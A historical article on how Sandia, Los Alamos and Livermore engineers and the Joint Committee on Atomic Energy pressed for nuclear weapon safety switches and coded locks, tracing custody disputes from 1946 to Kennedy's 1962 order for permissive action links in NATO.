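# Permissive action links and nuclear weapon safety: how scientists pressed for technical controls

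## What must nuclear weapon safety prevent, and who held the weapons?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. By then, engineers and physicists at the American weapons laboratories had spent several years pressing for technical controls, including switches that would keep a crash or a fire from setting a weapon off. They did so because the armed services had taken over most of the weapons during the 1950s from the civilian agency that first held them, and because weapons had changed in the same decade so that a bomb on a parked aircraft could already contain every part it needed to explode.

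### Four dangers

In most nuclear weapons, a shell of ordinary high explosive compresses a core of plutonium or enriched uranium, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. A crash or fire can set off that explosive even if nobody has armed the weapon, and in the worst case cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers call the measures to prevent this "nuclear detonation safety." *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a detonation as any nuclear release greater than the energy of four pounds of TNT. Under its standards, designers must limit the chance of a detonation to one in a million per accident, and to one in a billion over the life of a weapon that never has an accident.

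A weapon can meet that standard and still do great harm. If the high explosive goes off and no chain reaction follows, the blast turns the plutonium into fine oxide particles, which can cause cancer in people who inhale them downwind. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C [safety, security and control] at Sandia National Laboratories*, treats this scattering as a separate safety problem. Stevens, an engineer in the weapons program for three decades, notes that the public became concerned about it only after the accidents at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968.

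Theft comes under security, which relies largely on guards, barriers and staff vetting. The remaining danger is that someone fires a weapon without an order, such as a mutinous officer or a thief who has got past the guards. Use control addresses this danger. The Department of Defense's standing directive, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), defines it as the measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. A PAL is one such measure. Stevens points out that engineers can estimate the odds of an accident but cannot meaningfully estimate those of a human plot, so they judge use control against imagined threats.

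Officials use the term "surety" to cover safety, security and use control. The three overlap in practice, and people in this history often conflated them, but a device that protects against one danger may do little about another.

### Always and never

The Pentagon's handbook records an insiders' phrase, the "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the President orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with describing the two demands as a dilemma. Any added lock or switch can fail when the order comes, but making a weapon quicker to fire removes a safeguard against accidents or deliberate misuse by someone with a grudge. During the Cold War there was heavy pressure to meet the "always" demand, because deterrence seemed to depend on the Soviet Union believing that American forces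 would strike back even after a surprise attack.

Neither "always" nor "never" was meant literally. Stevens recounts that the first designers aimed for fewer than one dud in fifty thousand uses, because the country had material for only a few bombs. When material became plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee of the laboratories and the military relaxed the goal to one in a hundred. "Never" came to mean one in a million. That figure counts accidents rather than uses, but the difference still shows which failure the designers feared more. The Pentagon's directive defines "prevent" as minimizing a possibility, with no absolute assurance.

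### The separate capsule

Safety had once been close to absolute. In the bombs of the late 1940s and early 1950s, the nuclear material sat in a removable capsule, which crews put into the weapon only when they prepared for a strike, often in the bomb bay after take-off. Later models had a mechanism that inserted the capsule in flight. If a bomb crashed without its capsule, the high explosive might detonate but could cause neither a nuclear explosion nor contamination, according to the Department of Defense (1986). HistoryNet describes a bomber pilot named Richardson who flew a training mission with a Mark 15 thermonuclear bomb but no capsule on the aircraft. At the time, President Dwight Eisenhower did not permit fully armed bombs on training flights.

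Storing the capsule separately was also a form of use control. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists separate storage of a vital part alongside coded locks because someone without the part, like someone without the code, cannot fire the weapon. An officer who wanted to use a bomb without orders first had to get the capsule, and in the early years a civilian had custody of it.

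### From civilian to military custody

That civilian worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 to design, build and hold the country's nuclear weapons. Five civilian commissioners ran it. The same law set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The President could order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed services, and the services asked for this for thirteen years. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), once top secret, describes the dispute in detail.

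The armed services wanted custody of the weapons, meaning legal and physical possession. In May 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the services' joint atomic weapons organization, argued that a single military command must control the weapons in an emergency, and that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed to have handled and repaired it beforehand. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the services could look after such complicated devices. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, added that designers learned how to improve the bombs by routinely inspecting them, and that soldiers could not make such improvements. That July, with Berlin under blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Harry Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, and declared custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

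Truman soon began to relax this refusal. After the Korean War began in 1950, he let the services store bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In April 1951 the AEC's next chairman, Gordon Dean, learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked for a small number of capsules as well. Dean called the White House and found that Truman had already decided to approve the request. The capsules went to Guam in June. In September 1952 Truman accepted the principle that the military should hold all weapons overseas, and as many at home as readiness required.

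By then, civilian custody had become rather weak. At one storage site around 1950, the AEC had eleven people and the military had about five hundred, and the military personnel did most of the inspection and maintenance. At least one AEC commissioner thought custody was "an empty concept".

In August 1955 Eisenhower tried a compromise. The services would hold the smaller weapons at their bases, while the AEC kept custody of any with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. AEC custodians moved onto military bases to guard the capsules. The Joint Chiefs complained within months, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson explained to the AEC that bombers sent away to escape a feared attack had to leave without their capsules, and so had to land again before they could strike. The AEC made concessions in 1956, and from February 1957 military officers acted as its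 custodians at all the dispersed sites. On 26 February 1959 Eisenhower ended the AEC's nominal custody of the dispersed weapons by transferring them all to the Department of Defense. The AEC kept only a reserve in storage. By then the stockpile had grown from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305.

After the transfer, the decision to use nuclear weapons remained the President's, although Eisenhower had given advance authority in 1956 for their use in the air defense of the United States. While the AEC held the capsules, a disobedient commander lacked a part he needed for a nuclear explosion. Once the military held them, the President depended on orders, guards and the discipline of the men in charge to prevent unauthorized use.

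### The sealed pit and the alert

The capsule was becoming obsolete. Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bombs, conceived a weapon whose nuclear material was permanently sealed inside the high explosive during manufacture. This sealed-pit design used scarce plutonium and uranium much more efficiently. Los Alamos and Livermore, its younger rival in California, designed the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia, in Albuquerque, designed the electrical and mechanical parts that armed and fired them.

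Earlier bombs ran on wet batteries, which crews had to charge and which lasted less than a month once installed, so a bomb in storage had no power source. Sandia's new thermal batteries stayed inert for years and delivered full power as soon as an electrical pulse set them off. Engineers called the new weapons "wooden bombs" because they needed about as much care in storage as a piece of wood. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for an air-defense missile, went into regular production in 1957, after an emergency version in December 1956. The weapon now carried its nuclear material and power supply at all times, and Stevens observes that nobody could any longer tell a peacetime configuration from a wartime one.

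Stevens cites the Pentagon's specifications for the earliest sealed-pit weapons, which set the acceptable chance of an accidental detonation between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000, far looser than the later limit of one in a million. The laboratories' delivery dates, which they treated as absolute, also worked against safety. When a Sandia engineer, Del Olson, reported a fault in a new safety switch, vice president Robert Poole made clear that the schedule could not slip. Olson and his colleagues fixed the switch in time, but Stevens thought the episode fairly reflected management's early commitment to safety.

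Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, feared that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its aircraft on the ground. It therefore introduced quick reaction alert, in which crews waited near loaded aircraft, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. SAC's own history (Strategic Air Command, 1991) dates the start to 1 October 1957. About 11 percent of SAC's 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers stood alert that year. The share reached one third in 1960 and one half in July 1961.

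According to HistoryNet, SAC had no sealed-pit bombs yet when Richardson made that training flight, so the first alert crews must have relied on the older kind, with a separate capsule. But the alert and the sealed pit each made the other more dangerous. A separate capsule is a nuisance to a crew with fifteen minutes to get airborne, and a complete bomb is a greater hazard on a fueled aircraft than in a bunker. Papers published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, include a Joint Chiefs requirement that part of SAC stand "fully armed" at all times and an early warning that a crash could scatter plutonium and force an evacuation. A 1959 Sandia study in the same collection described safety with weapons at such readiness as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

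### Weapons for allied forces

Some American weapons in Europe were meant for allied aircraft and missiles, which raised a further difficulty. In December 1957 the governments of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) agreed to build up stocks of American warheads that their own forces could use in a war. But Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited foreign governments, among others, from possessing American nuclear weapons. When Congress amended the act in 1958, Defense Department witnesses assured it that the nuclear components would stay apart from the aircraft or missile that was to carry them.

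The Pentagon therefore needed a definition of custody that would satisfy the law and still let an ally fire quickly. According to the Department of Defense's custody history, it decided that Americans must control access so tightly that "it would take an act of force" to get a weapon without permission. The ally guarded the site from outside attack, and an American detachment kept the weapon. This worked well enough with slower systems. The custodian could mount a warhead on an allied missile but withhold its capsule or, in a sealed-pit weapon, the arming plug, and the warhead could not detonate without it. Such precautions were much harder with a fighter-bomber on fifteen-minute alert, and by 1960 NATO's commander had authorized two aircraft in each of the more capable allied squadrons to stand on this alert.

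Members of Congress and the executive branch disagreed about whether a bomb loaded on an ally's aircraft was still in American custody. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, thought that loading it amounted to joint possession and that Congress would have to change the law. Representative Chet Holifield, also of the committee, would accept an American guard beside a parked aircraft, but considered custody lost once the aircraft took off. The Defense and State Departments held that the arrangements were lawful and that the President could let the aircraft take off when an attack was imminent. The committee also objected that it was learning of some of these arrangements late or by its own efforts, although the law had required the Pentagon to keep it fully informed since 1954. In the autumn of 1960 it sent a subcommittee under Holifield to Europe to look at the weapons.

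## Who proposed locks and safety switches before 1960?

By the time Holifield's subcommittee left for Europe, engineers and analysts had been working on safety devices and locks for more than three years. Donald Quarles, Sandia's president until 1953, did much to start this work. Early in 1957, as Secretary of the Air Force, he returned to Albuquerque for a briefing on the new sealed-pit weapons. According to Stevens, Quarles was uneasy about the first of them, the W25.

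His concern led to a board of military officers under Navy captain William Klee, which began work on 8 February. The board examined the fourteen sealed-pit projects then in development and reported in under seven weeks. It made eighteen recommendations, some of which required fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. People at Sandia complained of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratories spent a year on their reply and proposed remedies in four reports.

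On 29 July 1957 Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, to request a broader study of how to make nuclear weapons safer. The heads of the laboratories agreed that Sandia would lead it, but later postponed it until they had dealt with Klee's findings.

### Carlson's report

Carl Carlson, who supervised systems engineering at Sandia, wrote the report. He started with past accidents but could learn little from them, because there was too little data and nobody understood precisely what had happened. Nobody had arranged to tell Sandia's engineers about future accidents either. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a later report by the same three laboratories, confirms that no formal procedure for reporting accidents existed before 1958. It lists only the accidents officially reported to Sandia. One happened in May 1957 at the air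 base next to Sandia, when a crew member in the bomb bay of a B-36 touched an exposed release cable. The bomb dropped, and its high explosive went off.

Other records were even less detailed. A declassified accident list from the Department of Defense (2023) covers three crashes in one entry, with no date or place for any of them. Its full description of what happened to one weapon is that it "detonated upon impact", which can only refer to its high explosive. Carlson's work helped bring about a joint accident center at Sandia Base in 1958, and the laboratories gained a place on the teams that went to crash sites.

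Carlson concluded that weapons could best be made safer through their electrical systems, either inside the bomb or warhead or in the aircraft or missile that carried it. Because the nuclear material was sealed in, engineers had to keep electrical power away from the detonators until someone meant to fire the weapon. Livermore preferred a mechanical obstacle within the nuclear part of the weapon, and had Sandia's California branch working on one. The laboratories took about a year to agree on a text, which came out in February 1959, nineteen months after Quarles's letter. Carlson resigned from Sandia, frustrated by his dealings with Livermore, but later returned.

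One of the simple remedies was a better control box for arming bombs from inside the aircraft. Sandia judged that the existing box made arming too easy, since it took only two switch movements. The crew also could not readily make a bomb safe again if it had somehow armed itself. Sandia designed a better box, but the armed services declined to pay for it. Stevens sees this as an early case of a lasting quarrel over money between advocates of safety and the people who had to buy weapons and keep them ready. The refusal cannot have lasted long, because he also says the new box reached SAC's bombers in 1958.

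A separate cockpit switch, known as the war-peace switch, followed in 1959. A second crew member had to operate it before the aircraft could release a nuclear bomb. Stevens gives its designation as T-280, which the National Security Archive (2022) corrects to T-380.

Carlson, an engineer, also suggested a locked cap over the connector through which a warhead receives its electrical signals. He proposed this crude lock well before Congress took an interest. Designers at the AEC's laboratories seldom used the idea, but in the early 1960s the Army fitted such caps to missiles already in the field, including the Honest John and the Nike Hercules.

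### Iklé and the lock inside the warhead

Much of the thinking about safety in these years was about probability. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman, of Stanford University, describes one attempt to decide how much risk of an accidental detonation the country should accept. The basic assumption, which Hellman is careful not to endorse, was that the expected number of American deaths per year could be about the same as from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. The comparison did not account for someone setting off a weapon on purpose.

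That person was a main concern of *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958). Fred Iklé, who later became Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. His study, dated 15 October 1958, drew attention in Washington to the dangers of both accidental and unauthorized detonations.

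Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* quotes a recollection, evidently Iklé's, that gives the main reasoning. Deterrence can stop a deliberate attack, but "it cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman." In the 1950s a single person, perhaps an airman, sometimes had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. The blog is a weak source for what Iklé thought in 1958, but this concern is consistent with his proposals.

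Some of those proposals concerned people. Stevens credits the study with helping to establish what became the Human Reliability Program, through which the military screens people for jobs where a mistake or a malicious act could be disastrous. Iklé also wanted wider use of sensors that would keep a weapon from firing outside its normal delivery and, in a phrase that Stevens quotes, "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead". Such a lock would still be in place if a thief got past the guards and took the weapon away.

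Stevens considers this perhaps the first conception of the permissive action link. It is hard to say how much of it was Iklé's alone, because he visited Sandia during the study to look at hardware and was in touch with Carlson. The physicist John Foster started a research program at Livermore at about the same time, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work. By the end of 1958, the idea was therefore circulating among a few people at RAND and the laboratories, none of whom had the authority to put a lock in a weapon.

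### A sensing switch for a missile warhead

Sandia had more success with a simpler device. In January 1958 an Air Force safety study group reviewed the W49, a warhead for the country's first long-range ballistic missiles. Stevens, then in his first year at Sandia, briefed the group. Bob Peurifoy's design team had dropped a safety switch from the warhead as unnecessary, reasoning that the warhead was inert until it received two independent electrical signals, which the missile would send only in flight.

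The officers were not reassured. They wrote that anyone who understood the circuits and had some equipment and a little time could detonate the warhead at full yield. Guards and fences were therefore, in their words, "the primary deterrent to intentional detonation". They said the same of every other warhead they had investigated.

Peurifoy refused to leave the problem to the guards. He immediately had Stevens get a prototype switch from a bomb project and fit two of them into the warhead's arming circuits. Each switch blocked the circuit until the forces of a real flight closed it. Don Cotter, another Sandia engineer, had been urging the use of such switches in bombs since 1955. Sandia rushed out kits to modify the W49, and the Air Force had them by August 1959.

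Sandia had planned for its switches to close when the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army's design office at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey objected. Picatinny made the equipment that armed the warhead and connected it to the Army's Jupiter missile, and this equipment also worked by sensing the missile's flight. Captain Samuel Skemp, the Army's project officer, argued that any gain in safety would come at the risk of interfering with Picatinny's equipment at the critical moment.

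The missile program was rushed after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and Sandia's engineers chose not to fight. They turned the switches the other way up so that the switches closed during launch. This gave up some protection late in the flight, but the engineers were worried about what might happen on the ground. They also renamed the switch from "trajectory sensing device", which sounded like a means of arming the weapon, to "environmental sensing device". Stevens recalls that Sandia had no formal authority to insist on any of this. The switches were installed because the Air Force's study group endorsed them, though the Army never accepted that they were needed.

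It is less clear whom the switches were meant to stop. The Air Force group had warned of sabotage, and Stevens lists sensing devices among Carlson's measures against deliberate acts. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of Mk38 Warhead* records a similar requirement for another missile warhead to have a device that sensed the missile's flight, to reduce the chance of a nuclear detonation through sabotage. Yet Stevens also writes that the W49 switches were meant to guard against unintentional acts by friendly troops who handled the warhead before it went into its missile. Foster had seen a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with a voltmeter, apparently as an unauthorized test.

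The devices were probably much better at preventing a technician's mistake than sabotage. In their 1961 report, the laboratories rated them effective during most storage, transport and handling, but warned that safeguards against mistakes might not work as well against someone trying to detonate the weapon. In April 1962, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *History of Mk49 Warhead*, the AEC asked for another device in the Jupiter's version of the warhead to prevent unauthorized detonation.

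By then Sandia had extended the sensing switches far beyond the W49. In May 1959 Stevens became coordinator of a multimillion-dollar program to put them, or an equivalent, into all the warheads bound for Europe. He was astonished that Sandia's own weapon teams resented it. Each team was used to choosing its own electrical design, and now management had ordered them all to fit the same kind of part. Some team leaders also disliked having to explain to their military contacts why a finished weapon needed a fix.

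Air Force officers objected to the switches' nickname, "goofproofers," and bluntly told a Sandia manager that they had no "goof-off" personnel. The engineers also disagreed, sometimes within a single team, about where in the circuits the switches belonged, and Sandia had no design safety department to settle the matter.

Sandia's managers decided to develop one miniature switch for most of the stockpile. This saved money, but a failure would have delayed nearly everything at once. The parts needed tolerances of about twenty millionths of an inch, which commercial manufacturers might not have been able to meet. According to Stevens, a supplier's process for coating the moving parts saved the project. He says the invention of the clean room by Sandia's Willis Whitfield also helped.

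### The safety studies and the right to vote

The group that alarmed Peurifoy belonged to the country's first organization devoted to nuclear weapon safety. The Air Force had set it up at Kirtland Air Force Base, beside Sandia, within two months of the Klee report. Its members were mostly officers from the commands that flew, supplied and maintained the weapons. They heard from the designers, looked at the hardware and the plans for using it, and recommended changes. The group issued thirteen reports in its first year.

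The military also contributed ideas. Del Olson, who sat on the early studies for Sandia, credited a logistics officer, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, with the idea of "positive measures". Rawlings saw that hardware alone could not provide the required level of safety, and that the troops' disciplined behavior had to count as part of the system. Stevens considers this thinking crucial to the two-man rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and to the screening program he also credits partly to Iklé.

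Olson voted on the studies as a full member, and so did his successor, Robert Kail. Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, who directed military applications at the AEC, thought an AEC representative should attend and give all possible help but not vote. Sandia's president, James McRae, agreed at first and then changed his mind. Sandia had a practical reason to want the vote, since its representative was the only technically trained person at most studies. McRae argued for it again just before he left Sandia in September 1958, and Starbird again refused.

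The Joint Chiefs had made each service responsible for analyzing the safety of its own sealed-pit weapons. The Army proposed to use subcommittees of the joint committees that were already coordinating each weapon's development. Five of each subcommittee's seven members would come from the Army. The AEC's Albuquerque office objected that the same committee would be promoting a weapon and judging its safety. The objection was sound, but it also applied to Sandia, whose engineers had designed much of the hardware under review. Sandia responded by putting its safety advisers in a different department from the engineers who ran weapon projects.

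In February 1960 the AEC settled the question of the vote with a compromise. An official from its Albuquerque office would be the member and cast its vote, and someone from a laboratory would advise him. The two were to present "a common front" in the discussions and take any remaining disagreement to their supervisors. An engineer who thought a weapon unsafe therefore had to persuade the AEC's official first.

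On 10 June 1960 the Department of Defense extended the Air Force's system to all the services with Directive 5030.15. Under its four standards, every nuclear weapon system had to have positive measures to:

- prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident or after a crew jettisoned it;
- prevent deliberate arming, launching, firing or release, except under emergency war orders or on the direction of competent authority;
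- prevent anyone from doing any of these things inadvertently;
- ensure adequate security.

Under the system Sandia Corporation describes, a group studied each weapon early in its development, again about ninety days before it entered service, and once more within a year afterwards. As far as practical, the members were to be people who had not designed or produced the weapon, and those who disagreed could file a minority report. The group also drafted safety rules for handling the weapon in peacetime. The military service, the Secretary of Defense and the AEC had to approve the rules, as did the President if crews were to fly with the weapon in peacetime.

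The directive's stated goal was "the maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Stevens reads this as favoring safety, although the qualification left plenty of room for argument. The laboratories argued in 1961 that safety and readiness did not always conflict, since commanders might reasonably be able to keep a safer weapon at a higher state of readiness.

The standard on deliberate use went furthest beyond what existing hardware could do. Stevens thinks its drafters had in mind the danger that Iklé had described. It committed the Pentagon to positive measures against a crew that fired without orders, but procedures alone could meet that commitment, and no American weapon yet contained a coded lock. Sandia had a switch that could serve as one. Its engineers had developed it for demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand, so there was no flight for a sensing device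 to detect.

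## How did the inspection of NATO bases lead to the 1962 order?

Don Wilkes, who developed new components at Sandia, invented the switch for demolition charges. It was an electromechanical device inside the weapon's case that stayed open until it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. The pulses closed the switch, as acceleration did in a missile. Stevens calls the series a code, though not in the cryptographer's sense.

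In 1960 Leon Smith and Don Cotter of Sandia gave a routine briefing on new safety components to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. Stevens traces the technical history of the locks to this meeting, though he did not work on them himself and relies on documents and conversations with people who did. The switch was then a safety device, but Agnew found another use for it after he went to Europe with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy at the end of the year.

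### The committee's grievance

James Ramey, the committee's executive director, set out its complaint in 1960 in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. His main example was the "two-key" arrangement for the Thor and Jupiter missiles, under which an American officer and an allied officer each had to turn a key before launch. The American warhead was already on the ally's missile, so in Ramey's view the United States had joint possession at most. The Pentagon did not officially tell the committee about the arrangement until the committee asked. It also kept the system classified as secret after reporters had toured a Thor base in England and published photographs of it.

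Ramey acknowledged that there might be good military reasons for the change, but he objected that Defense Department witnesses had told Congress something different in 1958 and that committee members had passed those assurances on to the House and Senate. He also asked whether officials were now applying abroad the "fictions" about custody that had already grown up between the AEC and the Pentagon at home. The committee had told its staff to study the question, and the European tour became part of that study.

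The committee had some leverage. It oversaw the AEC's budget, and since 1958 the law had required military agreements on nuclear cooperation to go before Congress for sixty days, during which the two houses could reject them. The Pentagon could avoid this review by having the U.S. armed services make arrangements directly with another country's, and the committee suspected it was doing so.

### Fifteen bases in eight countries

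Holifield's party travelled in November and December 1960. In its letter to Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) counted more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The party included Senator Wallace Bennett, Representatives Wayne Aspinall, Craig Hosmer and Jack Westland, and AEC commissioner John Graham. Agnew went as scientific adviser. John Foster of Livermore also advised the committee on the locks, though it is unclear whether he made the trip.

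The best-known story about the locks comes from this tour. Later writers describe an allied alert aircraft on the runway in Germany and in Turkey, loaded with nuclear weapons, with its pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone at the German airfield asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

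Those who tell the story admit that its details are hazy. The exchange about the bomb almost certainly comes from Agnew himself, who has the last word in it. The armed aircraft are better documented. In September 1962 Holifield described the tour to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session transcribed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said that the United States had "just a token custody" while friendly nations had real custody for all practical purposes, and he mentioned weapons aboard alert aircraft "sitting on the runway". In its report to Kennedy, the committee likewise objected to American forces' limited possession of weapons "on planes on the pad". The loaded aircraft can therefore be treated as fact, but neither passage mentions a sentry, so his reply is best treated as Agnew's anecdote.

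The party also noticed that one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, in Paris. Holifield thought the risk of espionage and sabotage was needlessly high in allied countries where the government seemed unstable or Communists might have infiltrated it.

According to Holifield, Agnew at that point suggested an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control. It would guard against an ally seizing the weapons, or against what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". Holifield and Stevens both credit Agnew with seeing that a switch designed for demolition charges could address the committee's worry about custody, but Stevens says he realized this after he came home.

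A lock was attractive because the bomb could stay on the allied aircraft while the pilot would still need an American to give him the means to unlock it. The government's other options were to remove the bombs from the aircraft, which would defeat the purpose of the alert, or to ask Congress to legalize joint possession. Eisenhower's State Department had refused to ask, and repeated in late December 1960 that such a law would limit American freedom of action.

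### What Holifield told Kennedy

Holifield sent the report to the White House on 15 February 1961, less than a month after Kennedy took office. The full committee had not yet organized for the new Congress, so only the five members who had made the trip endorsed it. Holifield hurried because Kennedy had already appointed Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, to head an advisory group on NATO.

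It is hard to tell which author contributed what. Holifield wrote that the members, the senior staff and consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore had gone through the text word for word, and that Graham had reviewed it for the AEC. The legal argument closely follows Ramey's paper. The proposal for an electronic device came from Agnew, and the committee had asked both him and Foster to look into it. Bennett's later remarks suggest that he shared Holifield's concern but had more sympathy for the Pentagon. He told Lemnitzer that he knew how hard it was to reconcile conditions in the field with the requirements of the law.

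The Department of Defense's custody history quotes the subcommittee's report at length and calls it a "cold scathing indictment". The subcommittee found that the State and Defense Departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It had "serious doubt" that American possession of weapons on alert aircraft met the law's requirements. It also complained about secrecy. NATO's commander had decided in January 1960 to place allied strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard, but the committee learned of the procedures only after they took effect in July. The subcommittee wanted the rules on custody written into agreements between governments, which Congress could review.

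In his covering letter, Holifield warned Kennedy about the possible consequences of an accidental or unauthorized detonation and called the custody system "fictional". He also complained that NATO was becoming too reliant on nuclear weapons, and that American, British and NATO planners were not coordinating their targets, particularly with regard to fallout. The practical recommendations included better communications, more people trained to deal with damaged weapons, and protection against rifle fire. The subcommittee offered six options for the future of the weapons, ranging from complete American possession to handing them over to individual allies.

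In a private appraisal of the report, the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) remarked that the travellers had found "what many of them hoped to find". It noted that they opposed building five Jupiter sites in Turkey and preferred to assign Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, to NATO. It also thought the committee was straying into political questions that belonged to others in Congress. Its suspicion about their motives was fair, given what Ramey had written before the trip. But the committee also had some reason for its distrust. According to the same appraisal, a State Department witness testifying in February 1960 about nuclear rockets for British fighters had "blurred as much as possible" the difference between war and readiness for a surprise attack.

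It is unclear how many weapons the subcommittee wanted to lock. The custody history lists a permissive action link on all weapons in NATO Europe among the subcommittee's recommendations. But the Pentagon compiled that history in 1978, and the term "permissive action link" did not exist in February 1961. Holifield remembered a more general recommendation for electronic devices to improve custody, command and control.

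### A halt to deliveries

On 16 January, four days before leaving office, Eisenhower had authorized the transfer of more weapons to the armed services. On 7 February the AEC's acting chairman, Graham, who had just been on the tour, told Kennedy that the commission would delay carrying out the order so that he could review it. The AEC's two reasons were doubt about sending still more weapons abroad, particularly to Western Europe, and the erosion of civilian control.

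The Joint Chiefs protested, and Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, denied that military custody eroded civilian control. But Gilpatric made a concession in April, when he recommended releasing the weapons meant for American forces and sending none to allied forces until the government had finished reviewing its policy. Kennedy approved this on 20 May. A month earlier he had approved a policy directive based on the work of Acheson's group, which had recommended quickly securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use.

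According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". The Archive says that he and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, held up deliveries to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. The delay gave officials who wanted stronger allied forces a reason to settle the question. Under Eisenhower, deliveries had continued despite the committee's complaints about custody.

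### Three reviews

Three high-level committees, all with chairmen from the military or the Defense Department, studied custody and the proposed locks over the next year. Marvin Stern, an assistant director of defense research and engineering, led the first in the spring of 1961. Retired Air Force General Earle Partridge led another that summer. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon's joint nuclear weapons organization, ran a Special Weapon Arming Committee the following winter. Del Olson of Sandia advised them on technical matters.

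The reviews reached different conclusions. Stevens reports that some recommended no hardware because they considered good security sufficient. Partridge's group worked during the Berlin crisis, and its findings are summarized in a National Security Archive guide that OpEdNews reprinted as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. The group thought the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate, but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allies. It noted that commanders had orders not to fire nuclear weapons, or make final preparations to fire them, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. It also mentioned "permissive links" as a way to strengthen control.

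Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that Partridge's group had not focused on the security of the weapons and that the Defense Department should look into it further. His concern was reasonable, since an order not to fire would do little to stop someone who had decided to disobey orders.

During these studies, the armed services insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link", the term Sandia's engineers had used, to "permissive action link". Stevens calls the change subtle but critical, and connects it with the arguments at the time between civilians and the military. The old name was still in use in August 1962, when Holifield was arranging hearings on the "Prescribed Action Link".

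Meanwhile the laboratories were competing for the work. In August 1961 Stevens took over the three laboratories' joint report on weapon safety and found that it contained what he calls a hard-sell section on an extreme version of the lock. Marvin Gustavson, who ran Foster's research program at Livermore, had written the section. Stevens tried to tone it down, though he knew little about the subject because Cotter and Smith were keeping their work quiet to avoid provoking the military services. Gustavson eventually told him that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement of the whole report if the rewriting continued. Sandia gave in, and the published version recommended that designers investigate ways of making weapons "more tamper-resistant".

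Sandia had the advantage of a device it could show people. Cotter and Smith took the hardware to Washington for a long series of briefings, in which Smith explained the device and Cotter explained how it would fit into the weapons. The display, including its control box, electronics and batteries, weighed about 25 pounds, and they carried it onto commercial flights from Albuquerque. Stevens thinks it was typical of Sandia to build a device and prove that it worked long before anyone in the military had asked for it.

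The engineers could not settle everything themselves. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote in a memorandum, since published by the National Security Archive, that they needed to know how well the devices had to perform, how much time they had, which weapons to protect, and who in the chain of command would hold the code.

### Memorandum 160

By the spring of 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume deliveries to allied forces. He discussed the matter with Holifield. On 1 May, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), Bundy, Gilpatric and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, met senior members of the committee, with Graham also present. Kennedy had therefore approved the deliveries at least five weeks before he signed the order for the locks.

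Kennedy had asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to work out with the AEC and the Pentagon what a crash program would involve. Wiesner reported on 29 May that hardware of "development quality" existed and that production could begin almost immediately. He described five programs of increasing size. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million.

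Kennedy chose the largest option and signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 on 6 June 1962. The memorandum, which appears with Wiesner's report in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to procure "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons that NATO commands held or would later receive, whether for American or allied forces. As Wiesner described the program, it also covered weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters.

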